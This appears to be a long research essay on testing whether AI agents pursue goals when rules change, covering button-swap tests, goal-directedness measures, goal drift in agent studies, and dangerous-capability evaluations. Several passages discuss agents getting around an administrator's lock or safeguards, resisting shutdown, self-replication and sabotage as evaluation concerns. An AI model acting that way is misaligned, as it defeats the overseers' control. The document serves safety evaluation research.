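**Placebo changes** are needed because new names alone can make an agent fail, as the web-shop test in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* shows. AgentLM-14b, a model trained on recordings of successful agents, scored 61.2 with the original command names, 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with arbitrary symbols, although the instructions still described what each command did. Models trained this way sometimes kept using the old names. GPT-3.5, which hadn't had this training, scored slightly higher with the new names than with the originals. But GPT-5-mini, also without this training, fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with arbitrary symbols, so the training isn't the only possible cause of such a drop.

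If an agent loses this much when nothing important has changed, its adaptation gap will exaggerate the difficulty of new dynamics. When a real change also alters how the environment looks, a fairer measure is

P<sub>placebo</sub> − P<sub>novel</sub>,

the success rate after a placebo change of similar appearance minus the rate after the real one. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time in the original environment, 75% after a placebo change and 60% after a real one has an adaptation gap of 30 points, but only 15 of them come from the new dynamics.

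**Arbitrary remapping** replaces the simple swap, which is easy to guess, with a less familiar assignment of directions to buttons. In a grid with four directions and four buttons, there are 24 possible assignments. Only one of the 23 that differ from the original reverses both pairs of opposite directions, so a system that assumes every button now does the opposite will usually be wrong. A rule such as "change buttons after two setbacks" also does badly, because a route with corners requires different buttons at different points.

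**Unfamiliar symbols** make it harder for a model to recognise a task or rely on the usual meanings of words. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, both with ordinary names and with every name replaced by a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems with ordinary names and 231 with random strings. GPT-5's total fell from 205 to 152.

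The strings didn't fully hide the problems, as Gemini's reasoning showed that it regularly recognised four of the eight types from their structure alone. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its success. It solved seven fewer problems both among the types it recognised (97 instead of 104) and among those it didn't (134 instead of 141).

New names can also make a problem harder to read. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the terms that describe the state of a block-stacking puzzle but left its solutions unchanged. A language model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, and it made more malformed and impossible moves. An experimenter who introduces strange names and new dynamics together can't tell which one caused a failure, so it is better to use the strange names from the start and change the dynamics later.

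**Feedback without verdicts** removes words such as "correct" and "failed", so the system sees only the new state. A system that merely obeys verdicts should then stop adapting. The experimenter must still ensure that the state contains enough information to adapt, or every system will fail.

A goal swap shows whether a system can reuse what it knows about the buttons. If the experimenter announces that the goal is now at the left end, a system that knows what the buttons do should press B straight away. One that changes buttons only after setbacks will start with A. In a harder version, the experimenter announces the new goal but also swaps what the buttons do without saying so. A goal-directed system should then try B, notice that it is moving right, and go back to A.

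The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Placebo change | Arbitrary remapping | Unfamiliar symbols | No verdicts | Announced goal swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing text about people who adapt | May switch if the text suggests trouble | Worse as the change gets stranger | Worse | Worse without words like "failed" | Follows the new goal if the wording makes that likely |
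| Recognising the test | May switch because it expects a hidden change | Fails if the known solution doesn't fit | Fails if the disguise works | Little effect if it still recognises the test | May continue with the usual goal |
| Obeying feedback | No switch | Slow trial and error | Little effect | Fails | Changes only after new verdicts |
| Predicting experts on training tasks | No switch if training included such changes | Succeeds if training covered similar mappings | Depends on how much names varied in training | Succeeds | Succeeds if goals varied in training |
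| Pursuing the stated goal | No switch | Succeeds after some exploration | Succeeds once it knows what the symbols mean | Succeeds if the state is informative | Changes course at once |

These predictions assume that the system is capable enough to do what each explanation requires. The last two rows are the hardest to tell apart, because a network trained to predict experts' actions across enough different mappings, names and goals will do everything a goal-seeker would. The best chance of telling them apart is to test a change that the network's training didn't cover, but outsiders rarely know which changes a commercial language model's training left out.

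### Changed goals in customer service

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in conversations where simulated customers of banks, airlines and shops change their goals partway through. In one task, a customer asks the agent to unlock a bank card and then wants to dispute a charge. The agent's tools work the same way throughout, so only the goal changes.

The researchers counted an agent as having recovered from a change if it acknowledged the new request and didn't transfer the customer to a human, even if it didn't complete the request. A separate performance score gave 45% of the weight to taking the right actions, 30% to following the rules and 25% to providing the right information.

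| Setting | Model | Changes recovered from | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 92.2% | 59.5% |
| Airline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2% | 69.9% |
| Airline | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% | 40.0% |
| Retail | GPT-4o | 88.0% | 50.7% |
| Retail | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.5% | 79.6% |
| Retail | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.5% | 51.3% |

GPT-4o acknowledged new airline requests most often, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more of the work. In retail, GPT-4o recovered from far more changes than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their task scores were almost the same. GPT-4o also made many redundant calls there, often looking up the same information again. So a recovery rate is weak evidence of how well an agent pursues its new goal.

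All three models are now old, so the figures mean little for current ones. A more lasting limitation is that the simulated customers often announced the change. An agent would do well if it obeyed its latest instruction, or if it continued the conversation as a good customer-service worker would. The benchmark shows that these agents were retargetable, in that they could usually accept a new goal, but it can't show why.

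Whether a goal-directed system should accept a new goal also depends on its original aim. A system that aims to do whatever the customer wants should switch goals when the customer does, but one that aims to finish unlocking the card has reason to continue. Gemini 2.5 Flash often kept to the old plan for several turns, and the recovery rate doesn't distinguish commitment to the old goal from slowness in noticing the new one.

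### When prediction amounts to pursuing a goal

One reply to all these alternatives is that the difference between them and goal pursuit stops mattering once a system adapts to enough kinds of change. If a system reaches the right outcome after swaps, arbitrary remappings and other changes that nobody prepared it for, one could still say that it is only predicting what an expert would do, but it reaches that outcome under either description. For safety, it hardly matters whether an agent that gets around an administrator's lock was pursuing a goal or imitating a determined programmer.

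A familiar objection in philosophy is that a lookup table listing the next button to press for every possible history could behave in the same way, and looking up an entry doesn't seem like pursuing anything. In practice, such a table would be too large to build for more than a short test. Each press in the corridor has two options and two possible results, so there are about a trillion possible histories after 20 presses and 10<sup>24</sup> after 40. A network that handles all of them must use something far more compact, such as a rule that relates actions to their effects.

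The objection is still a useful warning about small tests. A table that covers ten kinds of swap will pass a test of those ten but may do anything on an eleventh. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't rule out a table either, because it concerns what a policy does, not how the system computes it. People who define goals by behaviour can accept this and call a complete table goal-directed, but those who think a goal must help produce the behaviour will want to look inside the system.

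The role-play objection is harder to dismiss. Douglas and colleagues cite an argument by Shanahan and others that a language model is best understood as a simulator that can play many characters and holds a weighted mixture of those that fit the text so far. On this view, the determination to reach the right end belongs to the character rather than the model, and a different prompt may produce a character who wanders or gives up.

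Bose found that a single sentence can have a large effect. Llama 3.3 70B conformed on 0.4% of trials when the prompt named the Asch experiment. When the prompt also described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, it conformed on 46.2%. With the invented symbols, the same description produced only 3.8%. (Bose cautions that the description comes close to telling the model to agree.)

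Goal-directed behaviour can do harm even when it is role-play, because the character may have access to real tools. But if the goal depends on the character, success in the corridor under one prompt is weak evidence of what the system will do under another. An experimenter could test for this dependence by repeating the button swap with prompts that describe a diligent assistant, a bored visitor and a cautious inspector, without mentioning the right end in any of them. If the system still reaches the right end under all three, the goal probably doesn't depend on the character. If it does so only as the diligent assistant, it would be more accurate to attribute the goal to the model and its prompt together.

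## Telling a missing goal from a missing ability

If a system keeps pressing A long after the swap, whatever character its prompt describes, its button presses look the same in any of four cases. It may not have detected that the buttons work differently, or it may have detected the change but be unable to find a new route. It may also have lost its goal along the way, or never had one.

An experimenter can narrow this down by giving the system different kinds of help:

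| Why it keeps pressing A | Told that something has changed | Told what each button now does | Reminded of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hasn't noticed the change | Looks for a new route | Presses B | No improvement |
| It can't find a new route | No improvement | Presses B | No improvement |
| It has lost the goal | No improvement | No improvement | Looks for a new route |
| It never had the goal | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

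AGNI's disclosed variant falls between the first two kinds of help, because the system is told what has changed but not what to do about it. Results are rarely this clear, because a system can have several problems at once. A language model might also take a description of the buttons as an instruction to press B, or adopt a goal for the first time from a message meant as a reminder. The last two rows are easier to tell apart before the swap, by checking whether the system stops heading right when the right end becomes worthless.

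*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a similar distinction. It describes agents that keep their skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. One agent could still get through the levels of a game but no longer aimed for the coin. The paper links capabilities roughly to understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to the reward. If that is right, a button swap tests a system's abilities more than its goal, so a missing ability should be the first explanation to consider when the system fails.

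*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) sets a stricter condition, under which a system has the wrong goal only if it can achieve the intended goal in the new environment but its behaviour fits a different one. A tester therefore has to measure ability before diagnosing a wrong goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) warns that a wrong goal is often hard to distinguish from a lack of ability in practice, because pursuing the wrong goal can also make a system look incompetent.

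The diagnosis affects what developers should do next. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the environment's transitions should help an incompetent system, but that such measures may be useless or harmful if the system has the wrong goal.

### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt and colleagues built a measure around this problem. They first estimate how well a system could do if it made full use of its abilities, and then compare this with how well it does:

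goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (attainable return − random return).

The return is the total reward, and the random return is what a system would earn by choosing actions at random. Suppose random choice earns 2 points, and the system earns 6 but could earn 10 with its abilities. Its goal-directedness score is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. A less able system that also earns 6 but could not have earned more scores 1. A negative score means the system did worse than random choice, and a score above 1 means the tester underestimated its abilities.

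The attainable return is hard to estimate. Everitt and colleagues do it by dividing a task into subtasks and testing the model on each one. In their simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times. Each reading has a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height, and averaging four readings halves the typical error.

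1. In a separate test, the model estimates the height of a single block, and the researchers record how far off it is.
2. A simulation takes the true heights of the blocks in the tower task, adds errors drawn from this record, and picks the two blocks that now seem tallest.
3. The average true height of these towers, over 10,000 simulations, is the attainable return.

The other tasks combine more abilities:

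| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Choose an arrangement and build it | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
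| Combined | Measure the blocks, choose an arrangement and build it | All of the above |

In Plan and Execute, a random action replaces the model's chosen one 20% of the time, and the feedback sometimes includes an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three to five blocks and 30 runs per setting. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the measure captures something more general than skill at one task.

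The clearest sign of unused ability was that the models measured too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring height was only one step in building a tower than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and started building anyway. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement.

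A longer context could have caused this drop. To check, the researchers took the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single context at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the full task themselves, so context length didn't fully explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it did much worse than its abilities allowed.

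These results are now old, and the test was already becoming too easy at the time. A commenter in the forum discussion *GDM paper* noted that the two best models scored above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, which leaves little room to show that a later model is more goal-directed. The commenter also pointed out that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks, with a known way to predict the overall result from them.

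The measure also assumes that a model tries harder on the subtasks than on the full task. If it makes equally little effort on both, the tester will underestimate its abilities. In the earlier example, a system that could earn 10 points but shows only enough ability for 6 on the subtasks would score 1 instead of 0.5. The score covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, which could conflict with measuring carefully.

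### Using the measure before and after a swap

Everitt and colleagues didn't change the rules during their tasks, but a tester could calculate their measure before and after a change in dynamics. Suppose two systems each earn 9 points in the original environment and 5.5 after the change:

| System and condition | Random return | Actual return | Attainable return | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
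| Either system, before the change | 2 | 9 | 10 | 0.88 |
| First system, after the change | 2 | 5.5 | 6 | 0.88 |
| Second system, after the change | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | 0.44 |

Both systems lost 3.5 points. The first used its abilities as fully as before, but they could earn fewer points under the new rules. The second could still have earned 10 points but earned only a little over half of them, which is the better evidence of a weak or missing goal.

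The tester has to measure the attainable return again after the change. Hershberger's hungry chicks could reach food in a normal runway, but this didn't show that they could reach it when they had to walk away from it. In the corridor, the tester could use three subtasks. In the first, the system gets a record of its moves and has to say whether the buttons still work as before. In the second, it only has to find out what each button does. In the third, it is told what the buttons do and has to reach the right end.

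The question in the first subtask suggests that the buttons may have changed, so a system might answer it perfectly and still never check for changes on its own. The tester could instead ask the system to watch the record and report anything unusual. If the second system's attainable return fell from 10 to 7 when measured this way, its score would rise from 0.44 to 0.70.

A tester should probably report both figures, because it isn't obvious which is right. Everitt and colleagues would count it against a model if it could have taken more measurements but didn't, and failing to check the buttons is similar. But their models were told that the readings contained errors, while nobody has told the corridor system that the buttons can change.

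The subtasks should also come after the same twenty successful runs that precede the swap, because a system that can find the correct button in an empty context may be less able to do so after a long record of A leading right.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a different measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random. The idea comes from Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does.

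To make predictions, the tester needs a model of how a system with that goal would behave at any level of competence. MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that still achieves a given level of success, which avoids adding assumptions about the system. For a single choice, the probability of action a in situation s is

π<sub>β</sub>(a | s) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of a in s).

The number β is zero for random behaviour and grows as the system becomes better at getting what it wants. If there are k possible actions, the score is

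max<sub>β</sub> E[ln π<sub>β</sub>(a | s) − ln(1/k)],

where E is the average over what the system really does. When there are several choices, the scores for each are added together.

In their example, a mouse knows which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1. The value of β that predicts the mouse best is ln 2, and the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

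The measure needs a correction before anyone can use it to test adaptation. Suppose the experimenter reverses the floor, so that the mouse always ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose:

| Mouse | Chooses the cheese's side | Gets the cheese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reversal | 80% | 80% | 0.19 |
| After the reversal, not adapted | 80% | 20% | 0.19 |
| After the reversal, adapted | 20% | 80% | 0.19 |

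The mouse that fails to adapt scores as well as the one that adapts, because the measure also treats reliably missing the cheese as strong evidence of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues mention a remedy in which the score becomes negative whenever a system does worse than random choice. The mouse that fails to adapt would then score −0.19.

A low score can also come from a lack of ability. For example, a mouse might always go toward the smell of cheese, even though the smell comes from the correct side only 60% of the time. If the tester compares its choices with the cheese's true location, the mouse scores 0.02. If the tester's model includes the smell, the same mouse scores 0.69, because it is doing the best it can with what it perceives. The measure can therefore account for limited senses only if the tester already knows about them.

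The tester doesn't have to know the exact goal. MacDermott and colleagues define three versions:

- **A known goal.** The tester supplies a utility function, and the score applies to that function alone.
- **A family of possible goals.** The tester supplies a range of utility functions, and the score is the highest that any of them achieves.
- **A target variable.** The tester names something the system might care about, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and considers every utility function that depends on it. Here there are effectively three, since the mouse can want the cheese, want to avoid it or be indifferent.

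The result still depends heavily on which variables the tester picks. If the tester counts the system's own actions as possible goals, every system that acts without randomness gets the maximum score, because its goal can always be described as doing exactly what it did. If the tester leaves out the variables that the system's goal concerns, the score may be misleadingly low. The tester must also be able to run other policies in the same environment, because recordings of the system's behaviour aren't enough.

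Changing a task can change a system's goal-directedness score even when the system performs the task equally well. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a cliff and gusts of wind, scoring the best policy as they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the stated goal fell as the goal grew, because more policies could reach it and success was therefore weaker evidence of aiming for it. The score for an unknown goal stayed high, because the best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, which made those squares look like its specific goal.

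A score from one environment may also be a poor guide to behaviour in another. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals, which still predict behaviour after a change, from goals that only happened to fit the behaviour beforehand. The two methods are complementary because the score measures how well a proposed goal fits a system's behaviour, and a change of rules tests whether it still fits when the goal requires different actions.

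### Can anyone measure this objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that these measures can't reveal an objective property of a system. Their main objection is that the same behaviour can fit goals described in more or less detail. A tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it by a certain margin. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow. Someone can add another condition to any goal a tester proposes, and the system's behaviour so far will often fit both descriptions.

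The corridor has the same problem, because the swap doesn't distinguish between several possible goals. A system that switches to B may aim to reach the right end, to reach it within ten presses, or to reach it only while someone is watching.

One reply is that further tests can separate any two of them, for example by limiting the number of presses or offering the mouse some yellow wax. Rajcic and Søgaard can answer, correctly, that there will always be a finer distinction left to test, but a tester rarely needs to test them all. A tester who worries that an agent will get around an administrator's lock needs to know whether the agent's goal gives it a reason to do so, but may not need to know whether it wants to finish by five o'clock.

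They also describe cases where the measures seem to fail. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes, so random behaviour looks the same as the best possible pursuit of the black hole. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero when a system can't affect the outcome. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives no score, because the attainable and random returns are equal and the tester would have to divide by zero. Giving no score seems right, because nothing the mouse does in this environment can show what it wants.

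Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measuring abilities separately could help with such cases, but their deeper objection is to measurement itself. If attributing a goal is justified because it helps with prediction, as Dennett held, then several attributions can be equally justified when they all predict well. A score then describes how well a system fits the tester's model, and would change if the tester used a different one.

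MacDermott and colleagues partly agree, since they treat their score as the evidence provided by a chosen set of variables. A car's speed also depends on a choice of reference point, but people who choose the same one get the same answer. Goals are harder to measure this way because nobody has agreed on a standard set of variables. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject the measures as practical tools, but they want researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable.

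Looking inside a system may not avoid the problem. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness. One experiment used a language model's internal activity to predict a stand-in for goal-directedness, which was whether training had scored the model on a few words of each text or on all of them. In reply, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier couldn't tell from a network's weights which task it had learned.

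This shows that goals can be hard to read from raw weights, but it is weak evidence against looking at internal activity, as Xu and Rivera did with their language model. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch how systems behave under varying constraints in realistic simulations. A test that changes the rules partway through fits that proposal fairly well.

### Judging actions by the model's own map

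Arghal and colleagues studied the behaviour and internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in grids of up to 15 × 15 squares.

Rotating or reflecting the layout, which doesn't change the dynamics, had no significant effect on the model, but a useless key distracted it. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It made few wrong moves, but 75% of them were towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, one of them through the key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key.

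Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may have contributed, since it explained at length that the agent must fetch the key before opening a door. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a similar case, in which a trained agent kept collecting keys after most of them were no longer useful for opening boxes. A detour like this could reflect a second goal or a habit. The model usually reached the real goal anyway.

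To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier, to identify what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70% of the time. On average, it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, even in the largest grids. The researchers worked out the best move on the map the probe produced and compared it with the model's actual move.

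Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This figure calls for caution because, with only four directions and often two good ones, a wrong move will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map by chance. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right on the real grid, depending on its size, so the probe must often have decoded the model's information about the grid incorrectly. The researchers also replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere. Replacing it in one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but replacing it in every layer at once always did. The model's choices therefore don't seem to depend on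 the map in any single layer they tested.

The approach could still be useful after a button swap. A tester could train a probe to read which way the model predicts each button will move it. If the model keeps pressing A and the probe indicates that it still predicts A will lead right, the model has probably failed to learn the new rule. If it predicts A will lead left and presses A anyway, a lost goal or a persistent habit becomes a more likely explanation. The tester would need to train the probe on many different button arrangements, because otherwise the probe might just output the usual one.

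### When the goal changes along the way

A system can also start with the right goal and lose it during a long task, which researchers call goal drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. For example, an agent that checks answers may become so intent on avoiding errors that it rejects correct answers. In the corridor, a system might start testing the buttons after the swap and keep testing them instead of heading for the right end. Its success rate would fall just as if it had failed to adapt.

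Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied goal drift in a simulated investment fund. In one experiment, the agent's main goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but it first had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that the fund was big enough, buy low-emission stocks and sell the others. The goal the agent should have been pursuing changed during the experiment, while the market kept working the same way.

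The researchers measured both drift through action, such as buying the wrong stocks, and drift through inaction, which meant failing to sell them. Both scores compare the agent with a baseline run in which nothing pulled it away from its main goal. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test would score 0.2 for drift through action.

GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs and showed only slight drift through inaction, even after 64 steps. Agents generally drifted more after spending longer on the temporary goal, and they drifted mostly when they had to change what they were doing.

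This looks very much like perseveration. To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, and most drift scores were much lower. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of random replies. They concluded that agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but called the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. An agent that copies its past behaviour would also struggle with a button swap, even if its goal had never changed.

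Asking an agent what its goal is can help distinguish a missing goal from a missing ability. At the end of runs that combined the switch with messages urging the agent to pursue profit, GPT-4o mini usually stated a goal that didn't match its instructions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But an agent may state the right goal and still not achieve it, as Menon, Saebo and colleagues found in several newer models (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026).

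All the newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps under pressure to abandon it, apart from minor fluctuations. Many did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Most models that took over a long run with a switch of goals recognised the new goal and invested new money correctly, but didn't sell the old stocks. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully.

Some of this apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini didn't fully follow its goal until the prompt stated that its budget included the stocks it already held. Models also recovered better in a second environment, where they only had to put hospital patients in order. Menon and colleagues think this may be because the task was simpler. If so, part of what they measured as drift was difficulty with the task.

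To separate drift from failed adaptation, a tester could save a long run just before the swap and continue it in two copies, as Ye did with the meeting tools. The buttons change in only one copy. If the system stops reaching the right end in both, the swap isn't the main problem, and the system may have lost its goal. If it fails only in the copy with the changed buttons, the tester can repeat the goal without mentioning the buttons. If the system then recovers, this suggests that the change had distracted it from its goal. If it still fails, it more likely lacks the ability, which the tester could check with the subtasks.

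## Using the test in dangerous-capability evaluations

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it could do serious harm and whether their safeguards would prevent it. AI companies try to find out with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test, for example, whether a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon or can run a cyberattack by itself. An adaptation test could add to these evaluations, because an agent that adapts well may find a way around a safeguard that blocks one of its actions.

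### What the evaluations decide

Most companies with a safety policy set capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first Critical rating. The company had concluded that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

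An evaluation result doesn't always lead to a fixed response. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it considers evaluation results together with the safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

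These decisions depend on both capability and propensity. Testers measure capability by giving a model good tools, plenty of computing time and prompts that bring out its best work. They measure propensity by giving it a choice and seeing what it does. Anthropic expects early safety arguments to rely mostly on what models can't do, and later ones to need evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage.

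In a capability evaluation, failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or prompts may bring out more. A model that fails to adapt in a test may therefore still adapt in real use.

### What the frameworks ask for

Google DeepMind's models come under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). None of the thresholds in the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI frameworks depends on a measure of how well a model adapts to changed rules or how strongly it pursues a goal. But several refer to related abilities:

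| Framework | Closest reference | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation", as part of the misalignment threshold | Developers should argue convincingly that the model won't carry out catastrophic sabotage |
| Google, April 2026 | Reasoning about means and ends that allows stealth and awareness of its situation | Google regularly assesses the risk from misalignment |
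| OpenAI, April 2025 | Carrying out a long series of actions without human direction | OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model also has a High or Critical capability |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | "Adaptation to hardened security defenses", as an example in the highest cyber tier | OpenAI won't release the model unless safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level |

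OpenAI's 2025 framework also has a research category called Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, which covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. Despite the word "Adaptation" in the name, relearning what a button does, as in the button-swap test, is at most a small part of what the category covers.

The companies could still use an adaptation test. Google expects its risk assessments to cover general abilities such as "agency", and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

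In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. An adaptation score wouldn't have settled that question, but it could help test narrower safety claims. For example, a company might argue that an agent is safe partly because it will stop and ask for help when it can't use its usual tool. If the agent regularly finds other ways to reach harmless goals, the company shouldn't rely on that argument.

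### A protocol with harmless goals

An evaluator can test adaptation without giving the model anything dangerous to do. For example, an agent could run a simulated parcel depot in which each parcel passes through two junctions on its way to one of nine bays. The agent picks one of three lanes at each junction. Its goal is to get each parcel to the recipient's bay, which is printed on the label. It can look up where a parcel went and call it back, so a mistake only delays the parcel.

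After about 20 parcels, the evaluator saves the session and continues it in five copies, each with 20 more parcels:

| Version | What happens in the depot | Message to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing changes | A routine note about opening hours |
| Changed | The first three lanes lead to different second junctions | The same routine note |
| Disclosed | The same change | A list of where each lane now leads |
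| Placebo | The lanes get new colours but lead to the same places | The same routine note |
| Goal-swapped | Nothing changes | A request to return each parcel to its sender's bay, also on the label |

In the changed version, the agent has to work out that a parcel reached the wrong bay because of a choice the agent made two steps earlier. This is harder than card sorting, where the feedback is about the latest answer.

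The evaluation could then proceed as follows:

1. **Write many tasks.** A hundred versions of the depot would mostly measure skill at running depots, so the evaluator also needs other settings, such as a greenhouse, a library and a railway timetable.
2. **Check that each task works.** A program that knows the new rules should be able to complete the changed version, and the old routine should fail there. The old routine should still work in the placebo version.
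3. **Keep the changes out of training data.** The evaluator doesn't publish the tasks, picks the new rules at random just before each session and gets the developer's agreement not to train on the logs.
4. **Give no hint that a change is coming.** The instructions don't mention tests, surprises or flexibility. The timing of the change varies between tasks, and every copy receives a message of similar length at that point, so receiving one doesn't give the change away.
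5. **Use the same settings throughout.** Reasoning effort, memory, tools and time limits can all affect the score, so they need to be the same in every version.
6. **Score the outcome and the revision separately.** The outcome is whether every parcel reached the correct bay in time. For the revision, a program reads the log and counts how many parcels went wrong before the agent changed its approach, and whether it used what it had learned on the next ones.

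The two scores can rank agents differently. One agent might work out the new layout after four parcels but run out of time with two left, while another delivers everything by trying every lane for each parcel. The second agent has the better outcome, but the first has made better use of what happened to its earlier parcels.

### How many tasks

With many tasks, the adaptation gap is the average difference in success over all the pairs. If a model succeeds in five out of five attempts at one original task and three out of five at its changed version, the difference for that pair is 0.4. The 95% margin of error on the average is about

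1.96 × s / √n,

where n is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of how much they vary between tasks. With 140 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.45, the margin is 1.96 × 0.45 / 11.83 = 0.075, or about 7.5 percentage points. If the measured gap is 20 points, the real one is probably between 12.5 and 27.5. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, or 560.

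Repeating the same tasks narrows the margin of error only up to a point. Suppose the model attempts each version of the 140 task pairs five times, and succeeds 90% of the time in the original versions and 60% in the changed ones. Even with unlimited attempts at these pairs, the margin would be at least 6.1 points, because some changes are harder for the model than others.

The pairs also need to be reasonably independent. If all 140 came from 14 basic designs, and a model always responded the same way to tasks with the same design, the evaluator would effectively have only 14 pairs and a margin of about 24 points.

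Comparing two models takes more data than measuring one. If each model's gap has a margin of 7.5 points and the errors are independent, the difference between the gaps has a margin of about 10.5 points. A model with a gap of 22 points would not clearly be more adaptable than one with a gap of 30. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing them task by task may reduce this margin.

### What each result would support

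| Result | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Success is about equal in the original, changed and placebo versions | The model adapts to changes like these | Whether it also copes with less familiar changes |
| Success falls in the changed version and returns in the disclosed one | The model has trouble discovering the change | Whether it looked at where the parcels went |
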